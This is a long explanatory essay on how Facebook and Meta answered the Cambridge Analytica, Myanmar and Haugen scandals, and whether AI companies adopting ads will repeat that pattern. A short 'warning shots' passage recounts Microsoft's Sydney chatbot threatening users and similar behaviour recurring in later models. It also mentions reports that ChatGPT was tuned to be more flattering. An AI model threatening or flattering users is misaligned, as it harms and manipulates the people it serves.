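# Facebook's responses to its scandals as a precedent for AI companies

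## What is the argument from Facebook's scandals, and who makes it?

Facebook is a social network that Mark Zuckerberg and fellow students launched at Harvard in 2004. Its parent company, which also owns Instagram and WhatsApp, renamed itself Meta in October 2021. By then the company had gone through three large scandals. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained and misused Facebook users' personal data. The same year Facebook conceded that people had used its service to incite violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of internal documents, including the company's own research on harms linked to its products.

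Critics of technology firms, and some writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), treat Facebook's responses to its scandals as a precedent. They expect an AI company to respond to a crisis as they think Facebook did, by apologizing and fixing whatever the public had just noticed without changing how it makes money.

### How Facebook earns its money

Facebook's business model is to offer its service for free and sell advertisements targeted using personal data. It therefore earns money from both its users' attention and their data. A user who stays ten minutes longer sees more ads, and an advertiser will pay more to reach someone whose data suggest they are likely to buy.

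To hold users' attention, Facebook uses engagement-based ranking, which orders what they see by how likely they are to click, comment, share or keep watching. In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security writer Bruce Schneier report that posts expressing extreme hostility to political opponents get the most engagement on Facebook and Twitter. They argue that a network that rewards engagement therefore also rewards outrage and the misinformation that accompanies it. They also argue that the need to impress advertisers pushes Facebook to collect more data, citing a Consumer Reports analysis that found more than 2,200 companies tracking each user's web activity on Facebook's behalf.

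If this account is right, some of Facebook's harms come from the same source as much of its revenue, so the company cannot remove those harms without losing revenue.

### The steps of the argument

The argument depends on a distinction between narrow fixes and structural changes. A *narrow fix* removes the particular fault a scandal exposed and leaves the business model as it was. A *structural change* alters the business model or who can overrule the company's managers. A new rule against some type of hateful post is a narrow fix, even if the company hires thousands of people at great expense to enforce it. Giving up ads targeted with personal data would be a structural change, as would creating an outside board that can reverse the chief executive's decisions.

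With those terms, the argument runs like this:

1. A scandal exposes a harm.
2. The harm comes at least partly from the company's business model.
3. The company apologises and makes a narrow fix.
4. The press and the public move on.
5. The business model stays, and the source of the harm stays with it.
6. AI companies face similar incentives, so they will probably respond in the same way.

The steps before the last are claims about Facebook's history that anyone can check against the record, but the last step is an analogy and needs separate evidence. The argument can also fail at a middle step. If a harm did not come from the business model, a narrow fix may be the right one, and a critic who complains that nothing structural changed has misdiagnosed the problem.

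### Who makes it

The argument above combines steps from different writers. The version that drew the most attention in 2026 came from Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. She had spent two years there helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February 2026 and explained why in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

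Her complaint was about advertising. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". The company later projected internally that it would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. But on 16 January 2026 it announced that it would test ads on American users of ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month tiers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, defended the decision at Davos as a way to bring AI to people who cannot pay for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

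Hitzig accepts that ads can pay for broad access, and she does not think they are immoral. In the essay, which DT Next reprinted, she expects the first ads to follow OpenAI's published principles, which say that ads will be clearly labeled, appear at the bottom of the answer and have no influence on it. She worries about later versions, because advertising gives OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". Her evidence is Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then abolished the votes. Facebook also marketed privacy changes as giving users more control, but the Federal Trade Commission found that they did the opposite.

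Hitzig names none of the three scandals. She describes Facebook's promises eroding gradually under commercial pressure, without the need for a crisis. Her account supports the claim about incentives, but she does not address the claim about crisis response. Her remedies, however, are structural in the sense defined above. She proposes a surcharge on business customers to subsidise everyone else, a board with binding authority over the use of conversational data for ads, or a trust that holds the data on users' behalf.

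In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported on 26 March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that it would extend the pilot to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. OpenAI took these measurements itself, a few weeks into the pilot, and Hitzig's forecast is about what happens once the company depends on ad revenue.

Sanders and Schneier had made a broader case in an essay two years earlier. They list five features that AI shares with social media: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in (the difficulty of leaving a service) and monopolization. They predicted that AI companies would come under pressure to put ads into conversations, where users could hardly tell a good recommendation from a paid one. OpenAI has since introduced ads, though under rules meant to keep them separate from the answers. Sanders and Schneier mention Cambridge Analytica only in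 a list of revelations after which American social media stayed largely unregulated. They focus most on legislators' failure, and they want regulation, antitrust enforcement and publicly built AI.

Napoli and Adi, in *On moving fast and breaking things . . . again*, likewise criticize governance. They say the missteps of the social media years were putting innovation first, trusting too much in self-regulation, and not having a dedicated regulator.

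Luca Belli co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team in 2017. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) recalls how platforms that were worried about their effects on society began to let outside researchers see internal data. No American law required this, and they later withdrew much of the access. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political ads, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring public posts. Belli sees the same weakness in AI, where companies choose their own safety tests, run them and publish the results. Chatbots are also harder to audit from outside, since only the user and the company see a conversation. Of these writers, Belli comes closest to describing a concession that companies made under pressure and withdrew when it eased.

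AI companies' incentives may differ from Facebook's. When Appel (2024) compared the two industries in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, most social media companies relied on advertising, while the prominent AI companies leaned towards subscriptions. OpenAI has since narrowed that difference by running ads in ChatGPT. Hitzig acknowledges that Anthropic says it will never run ads in its chatbot, Claude. She also points to reports that OpenAI already optimized ChatGPT for daily active users, probably by making it more flattering. If those reports are right, a company can pursue engagement without advertisers, and the analogy with Facebook does not depend wholly on ads.

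### Doubts about warning shots

Other writers, who worry about AI escaping human control, make a similar forecast. They ask whether people would act after a *warning shot*, an AI incident that does limited harm but shows that a much worse one is possible. Neither of the two texts below bases its argument on Facebook's scandals.

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that calling an incident a warning shot is an interpretation. By definition, nothing terrible happened, so anyone can call the incident a minor bug. His example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Microsoft patched it and people turned it into a joke, but Gwern thinks the patches fixed nothing fundamental, and similar behaviour kept appearing in later models from several companies.

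Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contrast AI with spaceflight in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could work out the probable causes and redesign the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong. Campaigners for a pause in AI development add that only people who already know what an incident would mean will take it as a warning, and that others will blame the wrong cause or get used to it.

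Retraining a model until a fault becomes rare looks much like a narrow fix, but the explanation differs. Facebook's critics think the company understood the source of the harm and kept it because it was profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers have reasons to play down bad news, but their main point is that nobody understands the models well enough to repair them, a problem that a change of business model would not solve.

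### Why outcry fades

Ananny and Gillespie's *Public Platforms* (2016), which predates all three scandals, gives the best account of how public anger leads to small concessions. They coined the term *public shock* for an incident that reveals how a platform works and provokes demands for change. If critics press hard enough, the company makes an exception to its usual practice.

Their main case is Uber, the ride-hailing company. When Hurricane Sandy closed New York's subway in October 2012, Uber's software raised fares, reportedly to more than double in many cases. After passengers complained of price gouging, Uber suspended the increase and gave up its own cut of fares, at a reported cost of $100,000. In July 2014 it agreed with New York's attorney general to cap prices in emergencies, and it applied the cap across the United States but not abroad. That December, as people fled a gunman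 in central Sydney, Uber's fares there rose to as much as four times normal. After more criticism, Uber dropped the increase, offered refunds and later apologised.

Ananny and Gillespie think this governs platforms badly. Each outcry concerns one company and one incident, and it subsides quickly once the company responds or the press finds another story. Outcries may even release frustration that could have built support for lasting rules. The company can hire crisis consultants. Because each user sees a personalised service, few people can tell how widespread a problem is. The exception leaves the underlying terms unchanged and may strengthen them, as when a cap on surge prices during emergencies implies that surge pricing is fine on other days. The company can also quietly undo the exception later.

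They acknowledge that some outcries led to substantive changes in design or policy. Their paper explains how a narrow fix can end a controversy, but one detailed case is not enough to tell how often that happens.

### Counting the changes

Political scientists at the University of Zurich and colleagues elsewhere have looked for the pattern in news coverage and platform policies. They collected 19,560 articles whose headlines named Facebook, Twitter or YouTube, published by 26 influential American and British news outlets between January 2005 and January 2021. Their software classed 34% of the articles as negative. The great majority of those were about Facebook, and negative coverage rose noticeably after the Cambridge Analytica reports. The researchers compared the articles with 252 substantial changes to the platforms' terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines, 126 of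 them at Facebook.

The statistical model estimates how likely a platform is to change a policy at a given moment, based on the negative coverage accumulated since its last change. Each additional unit of negative coverage raised that likelihood by 6%. The effect was strongest in the first three months and lasted about 32 weeks. The company's profits made no detectable difference, and more news about regulatory action was associated with fewer policy changes. Because the study is observational, it cannot prove that the coverage caused the changes.

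Bad press does seem to move these companies to act. But revised user policies are mostly the kind of change that the argument calls narrow. The researchers did not examine what the 252 revisions contained, so all of them could be narrow fixes, and the argument would still stand. The researchers also tested whether policy changes affected negative coverage, which bears on the claim that attention fades. They found no significant effect one to four weeks later.

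Decode Democracy, an American campaign group, judged the substance of platforms' policy changes in *All Change, No Fix* (2021). It counted 321 changes at nine platforms between August 2019 and January 2021, a period that included the pandemic and a presidential election. Facebook made 110 of them, only four of which gave users more power over what they saw. Many came late. Facebook adopted its policy on false claims about coronavirus vaccines on 3 December 2020, less than two weeks before the first Americans received a dose. Some did not last. In March 2020 Facebook announced a ban on ads for hand sanitiser and testing kits, but it had dropped the ban by August.

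Decode Democracy called the changes "temporary bandages" on a business model that amplifies divisive content for profit. The timing of the changes supports the charge that platforms react instead of preparing. The group also cites the number of changes, but this is weak evidence, since a company could revise its rules many times whether or not it was also rethinking how it made money. The group was also campaigning for new legislation, and it concedes that the effects of the changes are hard to quantify.

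### The opposite lesson

Some people close to platform safety work draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same years. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) write that scandals "forced companies to take safety and integrity more seriously". They point to automated systems that now remove incitement and fraud more accurately, and to roughly 80 pages of public standards that Meta still applies after Zuckerberg loosened its rules on immigration and gender identity. When they wrote, OpenAI's equivalent guidelines were little more than 1,000 words long. On this view, AI companies should copy what social media companies learned. Carozza and Nossel have a stake in this as members of the Oversight Board, the outside body that Meta set up to rule on disputed content. They also grant that platforms prefer as few restraints as they can get away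 with.

Antonina Vykhrest, who worked on digital safety at TikTok, agrees that platforms have knowledge to pass on. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, named for the public turn against technology companies around 2018, Vykhrest (2025) recommends that AI companies assess risks before launch, put specialists such as child development experts on product teams, publish failed safety tests, prepare for harms nobody foresaw, and bring affected communities into design. Platforms learned these things slowly. For example, companies set up a shared database for recognising terrorist material only after years of Islamic State propaganda. In her telling, AI companies can start from what the platforms eventually learned. Belli, who also has experience inside a platform, trusts voluntary measures far less.

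The two readings are partly compatible. A critic can grant every improvement that Carozza and Nossel list and still call it a narrow fix, because Meta continues to sell targeted ads to people whose attention it holds. The two sides disagree about the cause of the harm. Better rules and detection would solve most of the problem if the harm comes mainly from what some users post, but if it comes from a system that profits from spreading such posts, moderators will always be dealing with the results. The Oversight Board is harder to classify than either side's other examples. It can overrule Meta's managers, which makes it a structural change on paper, but its binding rulings cover content and not the advertising business.

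## What did Facebook change after Cambridge Analytica and Myanmar?

The Cambridge Analytica affair began with a personality quiz. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, built a Facebook app around one. His company had a contract to supply data on American voters to SCL Elections, the British firm behind Cambridge Analytica. It collected the data like this:

1. Survey companies recruited American adults and paid them a few dollars each to take the quiz.
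2. To get the money, they had to log in with Facebook and let the app read their profiles, including the pages they had liked.
3. Facebook also let apps read data about a user's friends, unless those friends had changed their privacy settings. Kogan's app took this data too, and nobody asked the friends.
4. From the quiz answers, Kogan's company worked out which likes went with which personality traits. It could then estimate the personalities of friends who had never seen the quiz.
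5. It matched the results to voter records and passed them to SCL.

About 270,000 people installed the app. In April 2018 Facebook put the number of affected profiles at up to 87 million, or roughly 320 for every person who installed it. Facebook had no record of exactly what the app took, so it calculated an upper limit by counting everyone whose data the app could have read.

Facebook's platform allowed Kogan's app to collect data about its users' friends, but Facebook objected to his passing that data to SCL. It learned of the transfer no later than December 2015, when The Guardian reported that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using the data. Facebook then removed the app and asked Kogan and SCL to certify that they had deleted the data, but it did not verify the deletion or tell the affected users. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission later accused Facebook of telling investors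 for two years that user data might be misused, when it already knew of a real case. Facebook paid $100 million to settle.

### The response in 2018

The Cambridge Analytica story broke again on 17 March 2018, this time with a whistleblower, Christopher Wylie, and the full scale of the data collection. Zuckerberg said nothing in public for four days, then apologised, and later apologised again in newspaper advertisements. In April he told Congress, over two days of hearings, that the failure was his mistake.

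Facebook cut the data an app received at login to a name, a photo and an email address, unless Facebook had reviewed the app. It ended an app's access to the data of anyone who had not used the app for three months, and restricted what developers could extract from groups, events and pages. It also promised to investigate every app that had held large amounts of data before 2014. By September 2019 it had suspended tens of thousands of apps from about 400 developers.

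Facebook did change advertising in one way, by closing Partner Categories, a service that let advertisers target people using information from outside data brokers. Advertisers could still target people using Facebook's own data, and that kind of targeting was the larger part of the business.

In April 2014, well before the scandal, Facebook announced that apps would lose the access to friends' data that Kogan had used, and gave existing apps a year to adjust. The FTC later alleged that some developers kept that access until at least June 2018. The 2018 changes therefore tightened an existing rule and removed exceptions to it.

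### The fines and the 2019 order

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018, the most the law allowed for conduct that predated the European Union's stricter privacy regulation. Facebook appealed, then paid a year later without admitting liability.

The American penalty was more than 7,000 times larger. In 2012 Facebook had agreed to an FTC order that barred it from deceiving users about their privacy. On 24 July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for breaking it. The FTC also required the company to restructure its handling of privacy "from the corporate board-level down". The main terms, which run for 20 years, were these:

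- Facebook's board had to create a privacy committee of independent directors, whom Zuckerberg could not dismiss on his own.
- Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers had to certify regularly that the company was complying. False certifications could expose him to civil or criminal penalties, as MPR News (2019) reported.
- An outside assessor had to review the privacy programme every two years.
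- Facebook had to review the privacy risks of each new product before launch and supervise outside apps more closely.
- It could no longer use phone numbers that people had supplied for account security to target advertisements.

Apart from the rule on phone numbers, the order did not restrict targeted advertising. Two of the five commissioners voted against it partly for that reason. Rohit Chopra wrote that the violations were "a direct result" of a business model based on behavioural advertising. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) describes Cambridge Analytica's profiling as a small-scale version of Facebook's own. Chopra also objected that the settlement gave the company's executives immunity and "ratifies Facebook’s governance structure instead of changing it", a line the Open Markets Institute's *After the FTC Fails to Fix Facebook* highlighted. Rebecca Kelly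 Slaughter, the other dissenter, would have sued the company and Zuckerberg, and wanted limits on the data Facebook could collect and use.

The three commissioners in the majority answered that a court was unlikely to give them more. They thought Congress, not the FTC, should decide how far a company may go in making money from personal data. That is a fair point about the agency's powers, but in making it they conceded the dissenters' description of what the order did.

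Facebook's annual reports show little sign of harm to the business. Advertising revenue rose from $39.9 billion in 2017 to $55.0 billion in 2018 and $69.7 billion in 2019, and made up about 98% of total revenue each year.

### Was a narrow fix enough?

Britain's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, examined Cambridge Analytica's seized servers and reported to Parliament in October 2020 that the firm had mostly used common techniques and widely available software. Much of the alarm in 2018 had come from the idea that it had a psychological weapon that could swing elections. Its claim to have thousands of data points on every American adult was probably an exaggeration, and its own staff had doubted that its models worked as well as the firm told customers. Denham also found no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum.

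Her findings weaken the critics' case. If the profiling persuaded few people, the clearest harm was that a stranger took the data of tens of millions of people without asking them. Facebook's limits on apps addressed that harm directly, and a company that has found and fixed the problem has some right to ask what else it should have done. Facebook did not need to give its data away to sell advertisements, and it arguably had a commercial reason to keep it.

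Chopra's objection still holds in a different form. He worried less about the leak than about Facebook's own daily use of the same data, which no limit on outside developers could change. But if that was his complaint, Cambridge Analytica illustrates it while providing little evidence for it.

### What the response cost

Facebook spent heavily on safety and security. In October 2017, with Congress asking about Russian interference in the 2016 election, it had already promised to double the 10,000 people working in these areas. It had more than 30,000 by the end of 2018, many of them contractors. In September 2021, the company said it had spent more than $13 billion on this work since 2016. Its advertising revenue from 2016 through 2020 was about $276 billion.

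On 25 July 2018 Facebook's finance chief, David Wehner, warned that revenue growth would slow and that profit margins would shrink over several years. The shares fell 19% the next day, reducing the company's market value by about $119 billion, at the time the largest one-day loss by any company in the history of the American stock market. The shares did not regain their old price until January 2020.

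It is hard to say how much of that fall the scandals caused. Wehner mentioned safety spending and new privacy choices for users, but also exchange rates and a shift towards formats that carried fewer advertisements. User numbers in Europe had also dipped as new privacy law took effect. Operating margins are better evidence of the scandals' effect. They fell from 50% in 2017 to 45% in 2018 and 34% in 2019, or about 41% in 2019 without the FTC's fine. This suggests that Facebook's response went beyond public relations, but not that it changed how it earned its money. In 2022 it agreed to pay users a further $725 million over Cambridge Analytica, without changing its business model.

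### What the UN found in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's military began what it called clearance operations in Rakhine State, after Rohingya insurgents attacked police and army posts. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. A three-member fact-finding mission, which the UN had set up in March 2017, interviewed 875 victims and witnesses, according to Nebehay of Reuters.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (August 2018) found that Myanmar's soldiers had killed civilians indiscriminately, gang-raped women and burned whole villages, and called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. It called for the prosecution of senior generals, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, so that a court could decide whether they were guilty of genocide.

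Its conclusions about Facebook were more guarded. In March the chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had spoken of social media's "determining role", a phrase that Time and many others repeated. The written report called Facebook "a useful instrument" for people spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It called the company's response "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months. It did not determine whether posts had led to violence offline, and recommended an independent investigation.

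Members of the mission reported a post to Facebook four times. The post called a human rights worker a traitor for supposedly cooperating with the mission, and it drew calls for his death. Each time, Facebook replied that the post broke no rule. The members then wrote to an official company address and got no answer (The Intercept, 2018). Facebook took the post down weeks later, after the mission found a contact inside the company.

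### What Facebook did about Myanmar

On the day the mission published its report, Facebook banned Min Aung Hlaing and the military's television network. It also removed dozens of pages and accounts that almost 12 million people followed, according to CyberScoop. That autumn, it also took down pages that looked like entertainment or beauty sites but were secretly run by soldiers.

Facebook also hired more people who could read the posts. In mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for all of Myanmar, based in Dublin. By November 2018 it had 99 native speakers, according to *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), a statement by one of its product policy managers. Warofka added that Facebook had acted on about 64,000 hateful posts in Myanmar in the third quarter of that year and had found 63% of them before any user complained, up from 13% at the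 end of 2017. This is a real improvement, but the figures don't include the hateful posts that Facebook missed.

Finally, Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit consultancy. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) took five months. Facebook paid for it, and BSR had editorial control. BSR concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence, and Facebook said it agreed. A legal scholar writing in Opinio Juris called the result "anodyne" (*Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, 2018). BSR's diagnosis also suited Facebook. In its introduction to the work, BSR attributed the trouble to a minority of users who wanted to undermine democracy and incite violence, which implied that the remedy was to find and stop those users.

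### Amnesty's case against the ranking system

Amnesty International rejected that diagnosis in *The Social Atrocity* (2022). It argued that Meta "substantially contributed" to the atrocities because Facebook's engagement-based ranking pushed anti-Rohingya posts to more people when they provoked reactions. In Amnesty's view, Facebook was therefore not a neutral platform that bad people had misused. Amnesty called on Meta to compensate the Rohingya and change its business model. Refugees had already asked the company for $1 million towards education in the camps in Bangladesh, and it had refused, saying that it did not do philanthropy directly.

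Amnesty's evidence is stronger on some points than on others. It documents the shortage of moderators and the years of warnings from Myanmar activists very well. Amnesty also uses the internal documents that Haugen disclosed to show that Facebook's staff knew in general terms how its systems amplified harmful content. In 2016 company researchers wrote that its recommendation systems made extremism worse, and in 2019 others wrote that optimising for engagement was a significant part of why hate speech flourished.

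The evidence about Myanmar is thinner. Activists said that during a 2014 campaign, users put anti-hate stickers on hateful posts, but Facebook's software counted the stickers as engagement and showed the posts to more people. According to an internal document from 2020, about 70% of the views of a video of Ashin Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk whom Facebook had already banned, came from Facebook's automatic suggestions of what to watch next. That figure covers only one video, three years after the massacres.

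Nobody outside Meta has the ranking data from 2017, so outsiders can't tell how much of the hatred spread through ranking and how much would have spread anyway from military pages with millions of followers. Amnesty has shown that ranking probably added to the harm, but not by how much, and "substantially" is somewhat stronger than its documents can prove.

### In court

In December 2021 Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California for more than $150 billion, alleging that Facebook's design had encouraged the content that incited the violence in Myanmar. A district judge dismissed the case, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 28 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence*, 2026). The appeals court relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. It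 also rejected the plaintiffs' attempt to get around Section 230 by invoking foreign law.

The court therefore never examined whether the ranking system had done what the refugees alleged. One of the judges, Marsha Berzon, agreed with the outcome only because precedent bound her, and would otherwise not have extended the protection to recommending content (Forster, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*). The law professor Eric Goldman disagrees. He argues in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that the case, though it involved a terrible tragedy, was a straightforward one for immunity. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

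In 2019 The Gambia brought a case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice over the military's own responsibility. On 19 November 2026 the judges ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It was the first time the court had found a state guilty of that crime, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026).

Meta was not on trial in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), because only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice. But the judges devoted a section of their judgment to what they called the "Facebook military network", and treated hate speech as one of the factors relevant to whether Myanmar intended genocide. They also held, by 14 votes to one, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling,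 explained* (2026), an online guide to the judgment. The ruling strengthens the evidence that the military used Facebook to spread hatred, but the case did not require the judges to settle whether Facebook's software helped to spread it.

### The rules of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on what people may say about immigration and gender identity, and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. It also decided to focus its automated systems on serious violations such as terrorism and child exploitation, and generally to wait for a user to complain before acting on lesser ones. Meta deleted a sentence in its hateful conduct policy that acknowledged such speech can promote violence offline.

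Zuckerberg justified the change by saying that the old system removed too many harmless posts. A few months later, Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, with small rises in bullying and violent content. Those averages offer little reassurance about a place like Myanmar, where the improvement Facebook advertised in 2018 was finding harmful posts before anyone complained. Meta's regular enforcement figures are mostly worldwide, so outsiders cannot tell what has happened to posts in Burmese.

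Facebook is still used to spread hatred of the Rohingya. In October 2026 attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Malaysia after two clips spread on Facebook, and police believe the clips prompted the attack. Ashley Kinseth, who describes the attack in New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026), blames reduced moderation as well as AI-generated videos. Burmese campaigners want more of what Facebook promised in 2018. Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) calls for "systemic change", but the measures it lists are better moderation in minority languages, action against repeat offenders and more openness about enforcement, none of which would change the advertising business.

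### Which changes lasted

Nearly everything Facebook did in these two cases was a narrow fix. The limits on apps have held up best, perhaps because Facebook gave up little by imposing them and the FTC's order now backs them. The ban on Myanmar's generals has also lasted. After the military seized power in February 2021, Facebook extended the ban to all remaining military accounts and to ads from military-owned companies.

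Moderation has proved less durable. It needs money and attention every day, and a company can reduce either without announcing it. In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements in Burmese that contained hate speech against the Rohingya, including calls for killing. Facebook approved all eight, and Global Witness withdrew them before they could run. Meta did not relax its rules until nearly three years later, so the reviewers it hired in 2018 had evidently not solved the problem even under the stricter rules.

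The only arguably structural change was the privacy oversight that the FTC imposed on Facebook, which gave independent directors and an outside assessor some say over what Zuckerberg had decided alone. The oversight remains in force, but Zuckerberg kept a majority of the shareholder votes, and in May 2023 the FTC accused the company of violating the order, citing gaps that the assessor had found in its privacy programme. Facebook kept targeted advertising and engagement-based ranking after both scandals, although in 2018 it reworked the formula behind its news feed.

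## What did Meta change after Frances Haugen's disclosures?

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 to work on election misinformation. Before she left in May 2021, she copied thousands of pages of internal research, slides and staff discussions. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. The Journal began publishing its reports on 13 September 2021, and Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. In the two earlier scandals, outsiders had misused Facebook, and the company could argue that it had noticed too late. Haugen's documents concerned the products themselves, and Facebook's own staff had written them.

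### The studies of teenage girls

On a 2019 slide, Facebook's researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In a March 2020 presentation, they reported that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

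Facebook objected to how the press read these numbers. It pointed out that the one-in-three figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems. Some of the research drew on only 40 teenagers. On 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The teenagers who traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram made up about 1% of everyone surveyed.

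Facebook was right about the denominators. But asking teenagers what Instagram does to them cannot establish cause, whether their answers are worrying or, like 11 of these, reassuring. An experiment would be better evidence, and Meta had run one. According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, people who stayed off Facebook for a week in a 2020 study reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. It said the method was flawed, which may be true, since the participants knew they had stopped using Facebook and may have expected to feel better. The study also tested only Facebook, so it provides little evidence about teenagers on Instagram.

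### The 2018 ranking change

Other documents dealt with engagement-based ranking. In January 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), especially discussion among friends and family. The software predicted how people would respond to each post and scored the post by adding up points for those responses. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30.

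People comment at length on things that make them angry. Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the new formula had pushed them towards attacking opponents. One Polish party estimated that negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% of its total.

In 2020 staff proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts that its software predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. An executive who discussed a wider version with Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but that the company would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI, or "meaningful social interactions", was Facebook's measure of engagement). This is the most direct support for the critics in the documents,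 because it shows that the company knew of a harm, had a remedy, and made wider use of the remedy conditional on not losing engagement.

For years, Facebook's ranking system gave the angry-face emoji more weight than a like, although the company's data scientists had found that posts that attracted it were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. In September 2020 Facebook cut the emoji's weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall, so the business model cannot explain why Facebook took so long to make the change.

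On the evening of Haugen's testimony, Zuckerberg wrote that it was "just not true" that the company put profit before safety. He said advertisers do not want their ads next to angry posts, and that Facebook had made the 2018 change knowing that people would spend less time on the site. But the internal documents show that people had been posting and commenting less before the change, and that staff worried users might eventually leave. A company can sensibly accept less time on its site now to keep its users for years, so the lost time does not show that Facebook put well-being first.

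### Measures for teenagers

Meta announced a series of changes over the next three years:

- In September 2021 it paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13.
- In December 2021 it introduced "Take a Break", which let users ask for a reminder after 10, 20 or 30 minutes.
- In January 2024 it began reminding teenagers late at night that they might want to close the app. Rogelberg (2024), in *Meta denies that its new ‘nighttime nudge’*, noted that the announcement came a day after newly unredacted documents from a New Mexico lawsuit over child safety. Meta denied a connection.
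- In September 2024 it launched Teen Accounts, which are private by default, restrict who can send messages, mute notifications at night and suggest leaving after an hour. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

Teen Accounts went well beyond the earlier measures because they applied automatically, but a teenager could still dismiss the suggestion to leave the app and keep scrolling.

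Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later advised Instagram, became the best-known critic of these features. In September 2025, he and several child safety groups published a report on their tests of 47 features. They judged that eight worked as advertised and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools.

Béjar's deeper complaint is about what Meta measures. He told a jury in August 2026 that the company designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even when this harmed their mental health, and that it earns nothing from people who put its apps down (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). If he is right, Meta reminds users to take breaks in apps otherwise designed to discourage them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record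 on child safety at the same trial. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) calls teenagers' safety "an absolute imperative" and cites Teen Accounts as evidence of the company's long-standing efforts.

### Less access for outsiders

While Meta added features for teenagers, it made its products harder to study. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in August 2021, shortly before Haugen's disclosures, so this was not a response to them. It said it had to protect users' privacy under the FTC's 2019 order, but an FTC official publicly replied that the order did not require the suspension. In October 2021, after the leaks, the company closed some internal discussion groups on safety to most of its staff.

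Meta shut CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before an American presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as how many people viewed a post. But researchers must apply to use it, and most news organisations do not qualify. Meta has less discretion over access in the EU because, as Belli points out, the Digital Services Act gives researchers who study systemic risks a legal route to platforms' public and private data. No American law provides such a route, and outsiders in the United States have relied instead on leaks and lawsuits.

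### The states go to trial

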